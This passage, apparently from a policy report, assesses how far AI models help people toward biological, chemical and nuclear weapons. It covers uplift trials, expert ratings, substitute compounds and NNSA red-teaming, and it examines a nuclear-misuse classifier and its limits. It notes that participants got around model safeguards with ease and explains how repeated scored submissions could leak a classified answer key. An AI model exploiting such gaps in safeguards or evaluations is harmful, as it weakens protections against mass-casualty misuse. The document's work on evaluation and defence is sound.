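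Novices gained far more from models when the work was entirely digital. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 people problems from eight sets of biology tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. Ten had backgrounds outside science and alternated between working with and without models. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and each worked either only with models or only without them. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

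Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them, or roughly three and a half times. The headline figure of "4.16 times more accurate" is an odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers per wrong answer in the two groups. The average score rose from 5.1% to 27.7%, above the expert average, on the Virology Capabilities Test, and from 10.4% to 41.3% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test.

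The laboratory trial's cell-culture result, converted to the same measure, is an odds ratio of about 1.8. Better models don't explain the gap, because both studies used models from the same period, including several of the same ones. Safeguards don't explain it either, because Active Site had switched the classifiers off, and 89.6% of Zhang and colleagues' participants showed no sign of difficulty getting around the safeguards on their models.

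The kind of work explains more of the difference, because someone answering a written question can score well by copying a correct answer from the model, whereas someone at a laboratory bench has to turn that answer into a physical result. The comparison groups also differed. Active Site's internet group had eight weeks to watch videos and learn from its mistakes, so a model could add less. Zhang and colleagues' participants had hours at most, and they answered very few questions correctly without models.

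Even in tasks done on a computer, people did not use the models' full ability. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 25.3%, while the best model working alone scored 49.2%. On one long virology task, having a model made no clear difference. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they gave everyone the key scientific paper, so those without models already had the most important help. Giving both groups good starting material can therefore shrink the measured uplift.

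The two studies agree less, and conflict less, than they seem to. The digital result shows that the models had useful knowledge and that novices could get some of it. It can't show how much of that knowledge would carry over to laboratory work, which Zhang and colleagues call an open question. The laboratory result doesn't show that the digital one was wrong, because it measured something else in different people.

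The largest gain on any of Zhang and colleagues' tasks was in designing DNA fragments on a computer, where people with models scored 77.8% and people without them scored 16.7%. In the laboratory trial, however, many people with models went wrong when choosing DNA fragments. The two tasks were not identical, and the people in Zhang and colleagues' study could program. Still, the contrast suggests that a good score on a well-defined digital exercise may not predict success even in the digital part of a messier project. Evaluators could test this directly by giving the same people both the written questions and the laboratory work.

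### When skilled people or robots do the handwork

OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes an experiment with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, that involved no novices. GPT-5 proposed changes to a standard method for copying harmless DNA in bacteria. Scientists carried out its proposals and returned the results, which the model used to plan the next round. The final version produced 79 times as many correct copies as the original from the same amount of starting DNA. The scientists confirmed the gain in three repeat experiments.

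The work shows that a model can contribute original and useful ideas when the people doing the lab work are competent. It doesn't measure uplift, because no comparison group of scientists tried to improve the method without GPT-5. The 79-fold gain is also specific to one set-up, in which most of the improvement came from a single simple change. It isn't comparable with Active Site's 1.4, which describes how often people succeed.

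Robots may eventually take over some of the handwork. In the same project, a robot reproduced most of the relative gain from an early version of the improved method, though it produced about a tenth as many bacterial colonies as people did. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) found in *ABC-Bench* that a small OpenAI model could write working instructions for a laboratory robot, which then assembled DNA correctly in three test experiments. These robots did short, well-defined jobs in laboratories that specialists had set up. The results are a reason to be careful about assuming that poor hand skills will always be a barrier, but they don't show that a novice could do without hand skills today.

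### Which way the biases run

Several features of the Active Site trial made success more likely than it would be for a real attacker. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to buy materials, set anything up or hide what they were doing. The virus was comparatively simple, and the researchers had simplified the DNA task. Participants could send their DNA to a commercial service and learn within a day whether they had assembled it correctly. Many were science students, who probably learn laboratory work faster than most people.

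Other features made success less likely. Participants had 156 hours of laboratory time, about four weeks of full-time work, and weren't allowed to study at home. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak estimate in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that a novice needs weeks to months to learn to run a protocol reliably and spot common failures, and years to learn to diagnose unfamiliar ones. If they are right, the trial ended while many participants were still learning the basics. A determined attacker could keep going longer, ask people for advice and work with others, none of which the trial allowed.

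It is harder to judge how participants' motivation compares with an attacker's. Participants received hourly pay and a completion bonus. The money kept most of them coming, but it is a weak substitute for the commitment of someone planning an attack. Twenty-five people dropped out or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counted them as failures. But an attacker might also give up, and participants had no reason to fear arrest or infection with a deadly virus.

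Participants may also have used the models badly. All of them had four hours of general training before the trial, but 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing culture might have helped the model diagnose the problem. The trial gives little evidence that better use would have improved results, since participants who used the models more or uploaded more images were not more successful at cell culture. However, people who were struggling may have asked for more help, which would hide any benefit. A trial that randomly gave some participants much more training in using models would test this better than usage records can.

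Trial conditions can affect the success rate and the uplift differently. A supplied laboratory raises the success rate in both groups, but it also removes work in which a model might have been especially useful, such as finding suppliers and planning purchases. The trial could therefore overstate how many people would succeed and still understate how much the model helps. Extra time could raise both groups' success rates but shrink the difference between them if the internet group caught up. Evaluators should report the two figures separately, because the success rate measures how reachable the goal is, while the uplift measures the model's contribution.

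Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, writes in a post for METR (2026) that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate real-world effects. That seems right for the size of the uplift. But the trial probably overstates how often an average novice working alone would succeed, because the distortions that make success look easier (the supplied laboratory, the simple virus and the separated tasks) are larger than those that make it look harder.

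### What has changed since mid-2025

Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and Hong and colleagues published the results six months after it ended. Righetti puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million and says it took four people more than a year. He proposes running such trials about every six months and using the results to check the cheaper written tests that developers give each new model. Adding another model to a trial costs little once the participants are in place.

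The models have improved considerably since then, and not only on written tests. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in the DNA task and handle badly worded questions much better. Both changes should particularly help novices.

OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, also makes it easier to measure how well models read untidy results. It introduces a benchmark of 100 routine laboratory tasks that use raw experimental data. OpenAI reports improvements from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra but says that models still fall short in some areas. The benchmark is closer to what Active Site's participants faced than questions that describe results tidily, though the person at the bench still has to collect the right data.

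None of this replaces a new trial, and nobody appears to have published one with 2026 models. After seeing the 2025 results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected only 7% of the model group to finish the core tasks in a 2026 repeat. They made that forecast before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how much of the trouble came from bad advice, so it may be too low. The forecasters also said that if five times as many people finished these proxy tasks with models as without (25% against 5%), their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 would roughly double, from 0.3% to 0.7%.

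There also appears to be no published laboratory trial of uplift in experienced biologists. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with university-level training may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. GPT-5's success with skilled scientists fits that idea. In the Active Site trial, prior biology experience made no detectable difference to how much models helped with cell culture, but all the participants were close to beginners.

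Righetti wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now, but expects these trials to be much harder to run. Experts are scarce, original research has no agreed measure of success, and work closer to a real threat needs stricter oversight. Experts also differ from one another far more than novices do, which makes small groups hard to compare. To address this, each expert could do two similar tasks, one with a model and one without, in random order. Researchers would then compare each expert's two results, and a few dozen experts might be enough to detect a useful effect.

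## Chemistry: using substitute compounds and expert ratings

A harmless chemistry exercise can closely match some parts of the real work and barely cover others. Textbooks and journals contain much of the underlying science. Making a harmless compound takes many of the same skills as making a dangerous one, such as controlling a reaction and purifying the product. Instruments can then identify the product and measure its purity, so scoring needs little judgement.

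Harmless substitutes can't reproduce the danger of working with a chemical weapons agent. A mistake that might only spoil a batch of an ordinary compound could kill a beginner handling the agent. Evaluators also can't hand out the controlled materials. Synthesis is only part of the task, because an attacker must also make enough of the substance, store it and release it. Quantity matters more than with a contagious virus, which multiplies in its victims. A bench exercise that ends with a few grams of a harmless product doesn't test any of these later steps.

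### Questions and written protocols

The easiest chemical proxy to run is the chemistry part of WMDP, a public multiple-choice test on topics close to restricted ones. It has 408 questions, about a third as many as the biology part. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) gives an expert score of 43.3%. By July 2025, all the leading models it compared had scored higher, as had Qwen-3-8b (54.7%) and Llama-3.1-8b (53.2%), which are small enough to run on a good home computer.

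The comparison suggests that chemical knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses is widely available, but the experts' score of 43.3% is a low bar. Guessing alone would earn 25%, and someone who knew only about 24% of the answers and guessed the rest would match the experts. Many of the questions were probably outside the experts' own specialities. A model can beat their score by knowing a little about everything, even if it can't guide someone through a synthesis.

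The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses harder written tests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes a private set of more than 280 open-ended chemistry questions. People with relevant PhDs score 48% on it. Models first beat them in the third quarter of 2024, about six months after they did so on the matching biology set. Experts score 38% on questions about failed chemistry experiments, and every leading model AISI tests is now better than experts at troubleshooting.

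AISI also asks models to write complete laboratory instructions, using a method that Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink set out in *Long-Form Tasks*. AI graders score the instructions from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means an essential component is missing. AISI tried some of the instructions in a laboratory to check the grades, but doesn't say whether any of them were for chemistry.

### What three expert ratings can support

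Expert ratings come closer to the target task because specialists can ask about a whole attack and follow up on weak answers. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had experts develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. A 0 means the model's help added nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search. A 3 means its help was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and a 4 means it offered insights that few experts could provide.

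Of the three chemistry experts, two found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, which corresponds to a score of 3. The third called it a very weak assistant and gave it 0. The median is 3, higher than the biology experts' median of 2, but the mean is 2. With so few ratings, whether the model looks stronger in chemistry than in biology depends on whether the median or the mean is used.

If the three were a random sample of chemistry experts, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all experts who would give the model at least a 3 would run from 9% to 99%. None of the three gave a 4, but that result would still be plausible if as many as 63% of all experts would give one. An evaluator would need ratings from 29 experts, none of them a 4, to bring that upper limit below 10%.

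The model may have scored zero because it is weak in that expert's speciality, or because the expert prompted it badly or read the scale more strictly. Refusals could also have contributed, since even the helpful-only version occasionally refused. Each expert rated a scenario that they had developed with the model, so the scores combine the model's ability with the expert's skill in using it. Anthropic could separate the two by having all three experts rate the same conversations. Mixing in unlabelled advice from a human specialist would also show what each expert means by a 3.

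Three ratings are more useful as a warning than as reassurance. If two specialists received expert-level help, the model can probably give such help to some people on some problems, even if a third specialist had a poor experience. Showing that the model can't replace a rare chemical weapons expert requires much broader evidence, because an attacker may need help in only one area, and the model may be strong in that area.

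The ratings also concern plans that nobody carried out. Experts judged the scenarios largely feasible, but the model guessed some figures, including yields and doses, and played down practical obstacles until someone challenged it. A wrong yield can make a plan unworkable at the scale an attacker needs, and someone reading the plan might not notice the mistake.

### How a joint category hides missing tests

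OpenAI and Anthropic both set joint thresholds for biology and chemistry, so a single rating may cover both fields even if the developer tested only one. For example, all four tests that OpenAI used to compare Astra with its High threshold concern biology. The table shows what three other evaluators report for each field.

| Evaluator | Evidence on biology | Evidence on chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 | Expert ratings, a planning exercise and five kinds of automated test | Three expert ratings |
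| Beam's developer | Tests of knowledge, agent tasks and refusals, and a human uplift trial | The chemistry part of WMDP |
| AISI | Questions, troubleshooting with and without images, written protocols, DNA design and a study of novices writing protocols | Questions, troubleshooting without images, and written protocols |

In each row, the evidence closest to practical work is mostly or entirely biological. The *Beam Model Technical Report* at least shows the gap in chemical evidence by giving chemical weapons a separate heading.

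Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 includes an automated benchmark in organic chemistry, a field in which Anthropic reports that the model leads. The card lists the results under the model's useful scientific abilities, not in the risk assessment. The benchmark could serve as a rough proxy test if specialists identified which problems use the skills that matter for a weapon.

Grouping chemical and biological weapons does little harm when a developer assumes its model has the dangerous capability. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities, so its safeguards are meant to cover both kinds of weapons, whatever the chemistry tests would have shown. Grouping becomes a problem when a developer claims that a model lacks a capability. Anthropic concludes that the model falls short of CB-2 in both fields, but most of the evidence comes from one. Developers could keep the joint category and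 still state a separate conclusion for chemistry, with the evidence for it.

### The missing laboratory trial

Nobody appears to have published a wet-lab trial of how much a model helps people do chemistry. AISI reports that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It doesn't say whether any of the tasks were chemical.

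A chemistry trial could copy much of the Active Site design, with a harmless compound in place of the virus. Specialists would have to choose a synthesis about as difficult as the target's. They would then have to pilot it, because both published biology trials misjudged how hard their tasks would be.

Supervision would be harder to arrange. Hong and colleagues even blocked email and messaging to keep out human help. In a chemistry laboratory, a supervisor must step in before a beginner does something dangerous, and the participant learns from each intervention that something was wrong. The evaluator could count every intervention as a failed attempt. But an attacker might survive some of those mistakes, so this rule would make the trial harder than the real task in one respect, while the harmless ingredients would make it easier in others.

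### How chemical defence uses substitutes

Military and safety laboratories have long needed to know whether masks, suits and detectors work against chemical weapons, but they can rarely test with the agents themselves. In the 1940s, researchers exposed people to a real blister agent and learned that suits leaked at the head, neck and ankles. Such human testing has since ended. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe two kinds of substitute for the agents: analogues, which resemble the agent in structure but are still considerably toxic, and simulants, which are safer.

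*Man in Simulant Testing (SST/MIST)* describes a test in which a person wears a suit with small samplers on the skin and does routine exercises in a high concentration of a non-toxic vapour, the simulant. Staff then analyse the samplers to measure how much vapour got in. A review committee judged the Army's simulant suitable for studying how an agent enters a suit, but not for drawing conclusions about the agent's effects on the body. In the National Academies' *Conclusions and Recommendations*, the committee suggested comparing how the agent and the simulant pass through samples of human skin.

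AI evaluators could limit their conclusions in the same way. If a harmless synthesis is a good proxy for laboratory technique but a useless one for large-scale production, its result should count only as evidence about technique.

### Calibrating a simulant against the real agent

US law forbids open-air testing with chemical agents, so the Army has to predict how equipment would perform against them in the field. The U.S. Army Test and Evaluation Command's *Test Operations Procedure (TOP) 08-2-140A Establishing an Agent-Simulant Technology Relationship (ASTR)* (2022) explains how to do this. Testers expose the same equipment to the agent and the simulant under matching conditions in a laboratory. In the simplest case, they then calculate a ratio:

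R = a / s

Here a is the measurement with the agent and s the measurement with the simulant. The procedure includes an example of a shelter, using made-up figures. The shelter's wall material admits twice as much agent as simulant (R = 2), while its filter admits equal amounts (R = 1). A model of the airflow combines these into a ratio of 1.2 for the whole shelter. If a simulant trial leaves 0.0010 mg/m³ of vapour inside, the agent would leave about 0.0012 mg/m³. In the example, each occupant would then have a 98% chance of feeling no effects, and the chance that all six feel none would be 0.98⁶, or 89%. The mission requires 80%, so the shelter passes, although the real chance is uncertain.

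The ratio applies only to the equipment, agent, simulant and conditions that the testers used. Even impurities can matter, because an enemy's agent may contain different ones from the domestic agent used in the laboratory. Before calculating the ratio, testers can set aside randomly chosen pairs of agent and simulant trials and later check whether the ratio predicts their results. AI evaluators rarely have such pairs, which is the main reason they can't say how far a proxy score is from the true value.

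If a barrier completely blocks the simulant, s is zero and the ratio is undefined. U is also undefined when nobody succeeds without a model. If everything gets through the barrier, the Army suggests repeating the trial with a weaker challenge. The equivalent for a saturated AI test is a harder task.

The Army also distinguishes simulants from stimulators, which are compounds that set off a detector's alarm. A stimulator can confirm that the alarm works, but testers can't use it to predict how well the detector would find the real agent. Two of the five chemistry benchmarks in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* have a similar limit, because they measure refusals rather than ability.

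### How well the simulants predicted

A US government project shows how large the errors can be. Respirator makers had asked for substitutes because they had no access to chemical agents and only a few certified laboratories could test with them. For *Estimating the Permeation Resistance of Nonporous Barrier Polymers to Sulfur Mustard (HD)* (2008), Rivin, Shuely and colleagues screened nine liquids and chose four as substitutes, two for a blister agent and two for a nerve agent. They measured how long each liquid took to break through three kinds of rubber.

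Each value in the table is the simulant's breakthrough time divided by the agent's, adjusted for the thickness of the rubber. A value above 1 means the simulant took longer than the agent to get through the rubber, which makes the rubber look safer than it is.

| Rubber | Two blister-agent simulants | Two nerve-agent simulants |
|---|---|---|
| Least resistant | 0.8 and 1.5 | 1.9 and 2.1 |
| Middle | 1.3 and 2.0 | 3.5 and 3.9 |
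| Most resistant | 0.7 and 1.2 | 2.2 and 2.2 |

The three rubbers ranked in the same order against both agents and all four simulants, though this was an easy test because the best rubber lasted at least 40 times as long as the worst. The simulants matched the agents less closely on time, taking longer in 10 of the 12 comparisons.

A correction factor would have helped only partly. On the best and worst rubbers, the nerve agent's simulants took about 2.1 times as long to break through as the agent itself. Applying that factor to the middle rubber would have overstated the agent's breakthrough time by roughly 70% to 90%. The exact ratios are uncertain because most simulant results come from two or three runs, compared with about 20 for the agents. Still, the example shows why the Army wants a separate calibration for each technology. A proxy calibrated on one family of AI models, or on one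 kind of synthesis, could mislead in the same way when used on another.

Rivin and colleagues recommend "safe-sided" simulants, which get through a material slightly more easily than the agent does. A material that resists such a simulant will probably resist the agent too, though some good materials will be rejected. The blister-agent simulants were mostly safe-sided on another measure, the steady rate at which liquid passed through, exceeding the agent in five of six comparisons. But the nerve-agent simulants took longer than the agent to break through in every comparison, which is the unsafe direction. A simulant can therefore be safe-sided on one measure but not on another.

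To support a claim that a model can't do a dangerous task, it is safer to use a proxy somewhat easier than that task, because failing it is stronger evidence that the model would fail the real one. A synthesis with fewer steps and ingredients that tolerate more error could work if it still requires the skills that limit an attacker. If the proxy is far too easy, every model will pass, including those that can't do the dangerous task.

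### What a calibrated chemical proxy would need

AI evaluators can't fully copy the Army's method, because a true paired trial would have novices make a weapons agent with a model's help. But they could calibrate the written part of an evaluation. Government chemists with the right permissions could write matched problems, one about a harmless compound and one about a restricted one, and grade several models on both. They would hold back some pairs to check whether a model's score on the harmless problems predicts its score on the restricted ones. If it does, evaluators elsewhere could use the harmless problems alone, as respirator makers use simulants.

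The US agency that certifies respirators still requires tests with live agents, so manufacturers use simulant results only to decide which materials to send to a certified laboratory. A developer could likewise use harmless chemistry problems to decide which models need a closer look from specialists with access to restricted material.

Publishing the calibration could itself help attackers. The Army almost always classifies performance data for equipment in use, because an enemy who knew both the simulant results and the ratio could work out how the equipment performs against the real agent. Attackers could likewise use a public, well-calibrated chemical proxy to find out which available model would help them most.

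## Nuclear: testing when the correct answers are classified

A government chemist who calibrates a harmless test against a dangerous one can share the harmless test with evaluators outside government. Nuclear evaluators outside government have less to work with. A company can write questions about unclassified physics and engineering and grade the answers using textbooks, but only people with security clearances know which answers would matter to someone building a weapon. They can't publish the answer key, and they often can't tell the company why a question is important.

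A test's questions can reveal sensitive information even without the answers, because a list of the problems that weapons specialists consider decisive would show a reader where the real obstacles are. When the US government released a 1967 study of weapon design based on public sources, its reviewers blacked out the list of those sources, according to the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified records. The selection was sensitive even though anyone could have read the publications in a library.

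US law treats nuclear weapons design information as secret from the moment someone creates it. If a company's model correctly answered a hard design question, the company might have secret material without anyone there being able to tell. A high score on unclassified questions shows that a model knows a lot of physics, which few people would doubt of a leading model, but not how much of that knowledge would help with a weapon.

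### Testing in a top-secret environment

One solution is to have people who know the answers test the model. In April 2024, Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Department of Energy agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. NNSA staff red-teamed Claude 3 Sonnet and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading model in a top-secret environment.

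The arrangement lets cleared specialists mark the model's answers, since they can recognise sensitive information. But Anthropic withheld the findings because they were sensitive. Outsiders don't know how many questions the staff asked, how hard they worked to get the model's best performance, or what they would have counted as a worrying result. Both models also date from 2024, so even a full set of results would be weak evidence about Claude Mythos 5.1.

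### A filter tested on invented conversations

The partnership's most detailed public results concern a classifier, an AI system that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email. After a year of red-teaming, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators that help distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level it could share with the company. Anthropic built the classifier from this list and announced it in August 2025.

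NNSA had to protect its secrets and Anthropic its users' conversations, so neither could give the other realistic test material. Instead, Anthropic took example prompts from the agency and generated more like them, some worrying and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300. Anthropic ran the prompts through the filter, NNSA checked the labels, and the two repeated the cycle to improve the filter's precision.

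The filter detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts, wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful. If there were about 300 prompts, the filter missed 11 or 12 of roughly 220 harmful ones and passed all of the roughly 80 harmless ones.

Eighty harmless prompts are too few to show how often the filter would raise a false alarm in use. The filter flagged none of them, but that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3.7%. If the true rate were 1% and the filter checked 100,000 harmless conversations about nuclear topics and 10 harmful ones, it would flag about 1,000 harmless conversations and 9 or 10 harmful ones. Almost all its flags would be false alarms, which the test couldn't show because most of its prompts were harmful.

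NNSA's expertise also shaped both the test prompts and the filter. The score therefore shows that the filter applies the agency's indicators well. If an attacker used an approach that the indicators don't cover, the test prompts probably wouldn't cover it either.

Real traffic was messier, and when events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the filter flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, recognised these as harmless. More encouragingly, the filter caught worrying prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. However, they were writing deliberately suspicious prompts, which are probably easier to catch than those of someone trying to look innocent.

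All of this evidence concerns how well the filter spots misuse, with invented prompts standing in for real conversations. A filter could label every conversation correctly even if the model it monitored could not answer any questions about nuclear physics, so the 96% accuracy doesn't show whether Claude could help someone design a weapon. Only the red-teaming tested that, and its results are secret.

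### Does a model need secrets to be dangerous?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and regards Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon as security theatre. According to the institute's summary of her argument, a language model is only as good as its training data, so Anthropic's filter is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

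The same reasoning applies to the red-teaming. If NNSA's staff probed a model that had never seen any secrets and got nothing sensitive out of it, the most likely explanation is that the model contained nothing sensitive. The result would not show that their questions were thorough, or that the same questions would draw sensitive information out of a more knowledgeable model.

Much of what governments classify about weapon design is physics and engineering, so a capable enough person or model might derive some of it from public science. Only cleared testers could recognise when a model had done so. The filter may be useful even if the model knows only public material, because a model that finds, checks and explains scattered information can save an attacker a lot of time.

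Khlaaf's objection is strong against treating a clean result from 2024 as proof of safety. It is weaker as a general argument that a model without classified information can't be dangerous, and it weakens further as models get better at original technical work. How much weaker it is depends on how far someone can get using only public sources, which the US government once tested in an experiment.

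### Three physicists without access to secrets

In 1964, the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, hired two physicists who had recently finished their PhDs and asked them to design a credible nuclear weapon from public information. A third joined in 1965, and one of the original two left in 1966. The laboratory called the project the Nth Country Experiment because officials wanted to know how easily another country might become a nuclear power. The project took about three years instead of the planned one.

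The National Security Archive's summary of the conclusion is that a government with nuclear ambitions and limited resources could develop a credible weapon. A State Department notice from the time also describes the design as workable.

Historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) is more cautious in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*. He points out that reviewers at the laboratory, using computer codes the physicists didn't have, disagreed with some of the physicists' figures and thought their confidence in the weapon's expected performance was unwarranted. Censors removed most of the review, so outsiders can't tell how serious the problems were. Wellerstein concludes that there is no evidence the design was a success, and that people shouldn't cite the experiment to show that designing a weapon is easy.

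The official accounts released since then suggest that success was more likely than Wellerstein allowed, but they are short and outsiders can't check them. The two views are also partly compatible, because a design might work even if its designers lacked good grounds for knowing how well. Either way, the physicists got far enough without classified information to undermine the idea that a model needs it to be of any use.

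The experiment is a poor guide to what novices could do. James Frank, who edited the laboratory's report, doubted that just any three physicists would have succeeded. He ranked these three in the top quarter of American physicists with PhDs.

It does suggest a baseline for measuring uplift. If able physicists can produce a design unaided, H is already high for people like them, so the ratio U can't rise much. An evaluator would learn more by measuring how much of the three years a model saves.

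### Keeping test-takers away from the answer key

The experiment's rules are useful to AI evaluators even if its result is in doubt. The laboratory had to prevent people who knew the answers from giving hints to people at the same site who didn't. The physicists could contact the committee overseeing them only in writing. Frank explained that this avoided leaks through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". The physicists held security clearances because the law would make anything they designed secret, but they had to avoid all contact with classified information.

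The table suggests how each rule could carry over to a test of an AI model.

| Rule at Livermore | What it guarded against | Equivalent for a model |
|---|---|---|
| The physicists used only public sources | Credit for leaked knowledge | The model and its search tools have no classified material |
| They could contact the committee only in writing | Unintended hints | People who haven't seen the answer key write the prompts, and the evaluator keeps a full record |
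| Cleared experts judged the design with better tools | The physicists marking their own work | Cleared specialists mark the answers on a secure system |
| The physicists learned the result only after their final briefing at Livermore | Adjusting the work to fit feedback | The developer receives one verdict after the last attempt |

The second rule is harder to apply to red-teaming than to a written test. A specialist who knows the answer may ask a follow-up question that steers the model away from a mistake, and the transcript will then overstate what an uncleared user could get. To avoid this, uncleared physicists could hold the conversations and cleared ones could mark them afterwards. An evaluator could also run both versions and use the difference to estimate how much the specialist contributed.

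The last rule matters because scores can reveal the answer key. Suppose a developer can submit answers to a classified test as often as it likes and sees its total score each time. It can change one answer at a time and learn from the change in score which answers are correct. An agency can prevent this by limiting the number of attempts and reporting only whether the model passed. But the developer then learns very little about why its model passed or failed.

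### What a design on paper leaves out

Frank did not think that anyone could hand over a weapon on "a few pieces of paper". He accepted that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but thought real understanding was much harder to transfer. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) generalize this idea in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They examined the history of nuclear weapons and designers' recollections, and concluded that tacit knowledge is crucial to developing the weapons. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, the weapons would in a qualified sense become uninvented, and anyone who wanted them again would partly have to reinvent them.

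One of their examples, which they recounted in The Independent, is the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. The physicists there at first expected the hard part to be producing the nuclear material, not turning it into a bomb. A future Nobel laureate advised a colleague not to join the laboratory because its task would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up needing several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

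The three physicists at Livermore had an easier task, which helps explain the contrast with Los Alamos. They knew that a bomb was possible, and they could read two decades of published science that the Los Alamos staff didn't have. They also stopped at a design, while Los Alamos had to build a bomb that worked.

Wellerstein adds that even experienced designers get much of their confidence from tests. The United States and the Soviet Union conducted thousands of nuclear tests between them and used the results to correct their equations. Those corrections are not public, and an AI model cannot derive them by reasoning alone.

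Biologists can partly make up for the limits of written tests by running a trial on a harmless virus. Nuclear evaluators have no equivalent exercise with a measurable result, so they must rely on a specialist's opinion of a design.

MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote long before a machine could answer follow-up questions or write simulation software. A model may therefore convey some know-how that used to require an experienced colleague, but nobody has published a test of how much.

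### Why material limits what a knowledge test can settle

Even a perfect test of knowledge would not measure access to fissile material, the kind of uranium or plutonium that a nuclear weapon needs. The National Security Archive calls this access the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. An appendix to the Livermore report estimated that a country would need about $60 million (roughly $600 million today) to build a plant to produce the material, and about $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred staff.

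In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, published in the CIA's journal, Dennis lists other things a state needs: chemists, specialists in materials and electronics, somewhere to build and test a device, and institutions able to manage a very large construction project. A model could help with the planning, but it can't provide the buildings or the people.

A simple formula shows how this affects the value of a test:

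P = M × K

Here P is the chance that someone gets a working weapon, M is the chance that they get the material, and K is the chance that they can then turn it into a weapon. If a model doubles K from 10% to 20%, P rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000 for a small group with a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting the material, and from 9% to 18% for a state with a 90% chance. These numbers are invented, but they show how the same improvement in knowledge can add far more to P for one user than for another.

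The strongest reassurance about small groups is that fissile material is hard to get. A model's failure on a nuclear test adds only a little more reassurance. Success on the test would be less alarming than an equally strong result in biology, where the starting materials are easier to obtain.

That reassurance depends on states guarding their stocks of nuclear material. A group that stole enough material would not need the plant, so its knowledge would matter a great deal. Robert Selden, one of the Livermore physicists, later said a terrorist group could develop a weapon if it was "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources. Wellerstein also notes that a weapon too weak to interest an army could still serve a terrorist's purpose. A test built around a state's requirements, as the Livermore experiment was, would therefore set the wrong pass mark for a terrorist group.

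A state that already has the facilities and physicists probably doesn't need a model to explain the basics, but a model might speed up its engineering. In June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced Aires Tide, an experimental flight test vehicle developed using AI, supercomputers and 3D printing. The agency reports that the project went from design to flight testing much faster and at lower cost. We can't tell from this how much of the saving came from AI. But the example suggests that a test of what a model offers a state should measure engineering time on a real project, because a nuclear physics exam would miss most of the benefit.

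### Radiological threats

A radiological weapon, or dirty bomb, uses ordinary explosives to spread radioactive material. It produces no nuclear explosion and needs no fissile material, so the strongest reassurance about nuclear weapons doesn't apply to it. But it would usually do far less damage than a nuclear weapon, mostly in the form of contamination and disruption.

When Anthropic announced its filter, Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) connected it with dirty bombs. But the published detection rate is for queries about nuclear weapons, so it is weak evidence of how well the filter would detect someone planning a radiological attack. Evaluators who report one result for "nuclear and radiological" risks could hide a gap in their evidence, as some do when they group chemistry with biology.

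### What developers and governments report in 2026

Recent public documents contain very little about nuclear tests. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 has long sections on chemical and biological evaluations but none on nuclear ones. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has chemical and biological thresholds, and another that lists "weapons development" among several fields in which AI could dangerously speed up research. Anthropic's evaluations under that last threshold currently cover only AI research. Anthropic's earlier safeguard plans had named chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks together.

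OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) lists "Nuclear and Radiological" as a research category, an area that could pose severe risks but doesn't yet meet the company's criteria for tracking. The summary of its GPT-5.6 card gives ratings for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, but not for nuclear weapons, although OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes nuclear and radiological risks for legal purposes. Google DeepMind appears to be an exception. The Future of Life Institute's comparison of developers, *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), lists one whose tests have covered all four kinds of weapon, and the threshold name it gives for that developer matches Google DeepMind's.

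If a system card has no nuclear section, readers can't use it to support a claim that the model lacks nuclear capability. Someone may still have tested the model, because classified testing might leave no public trace.

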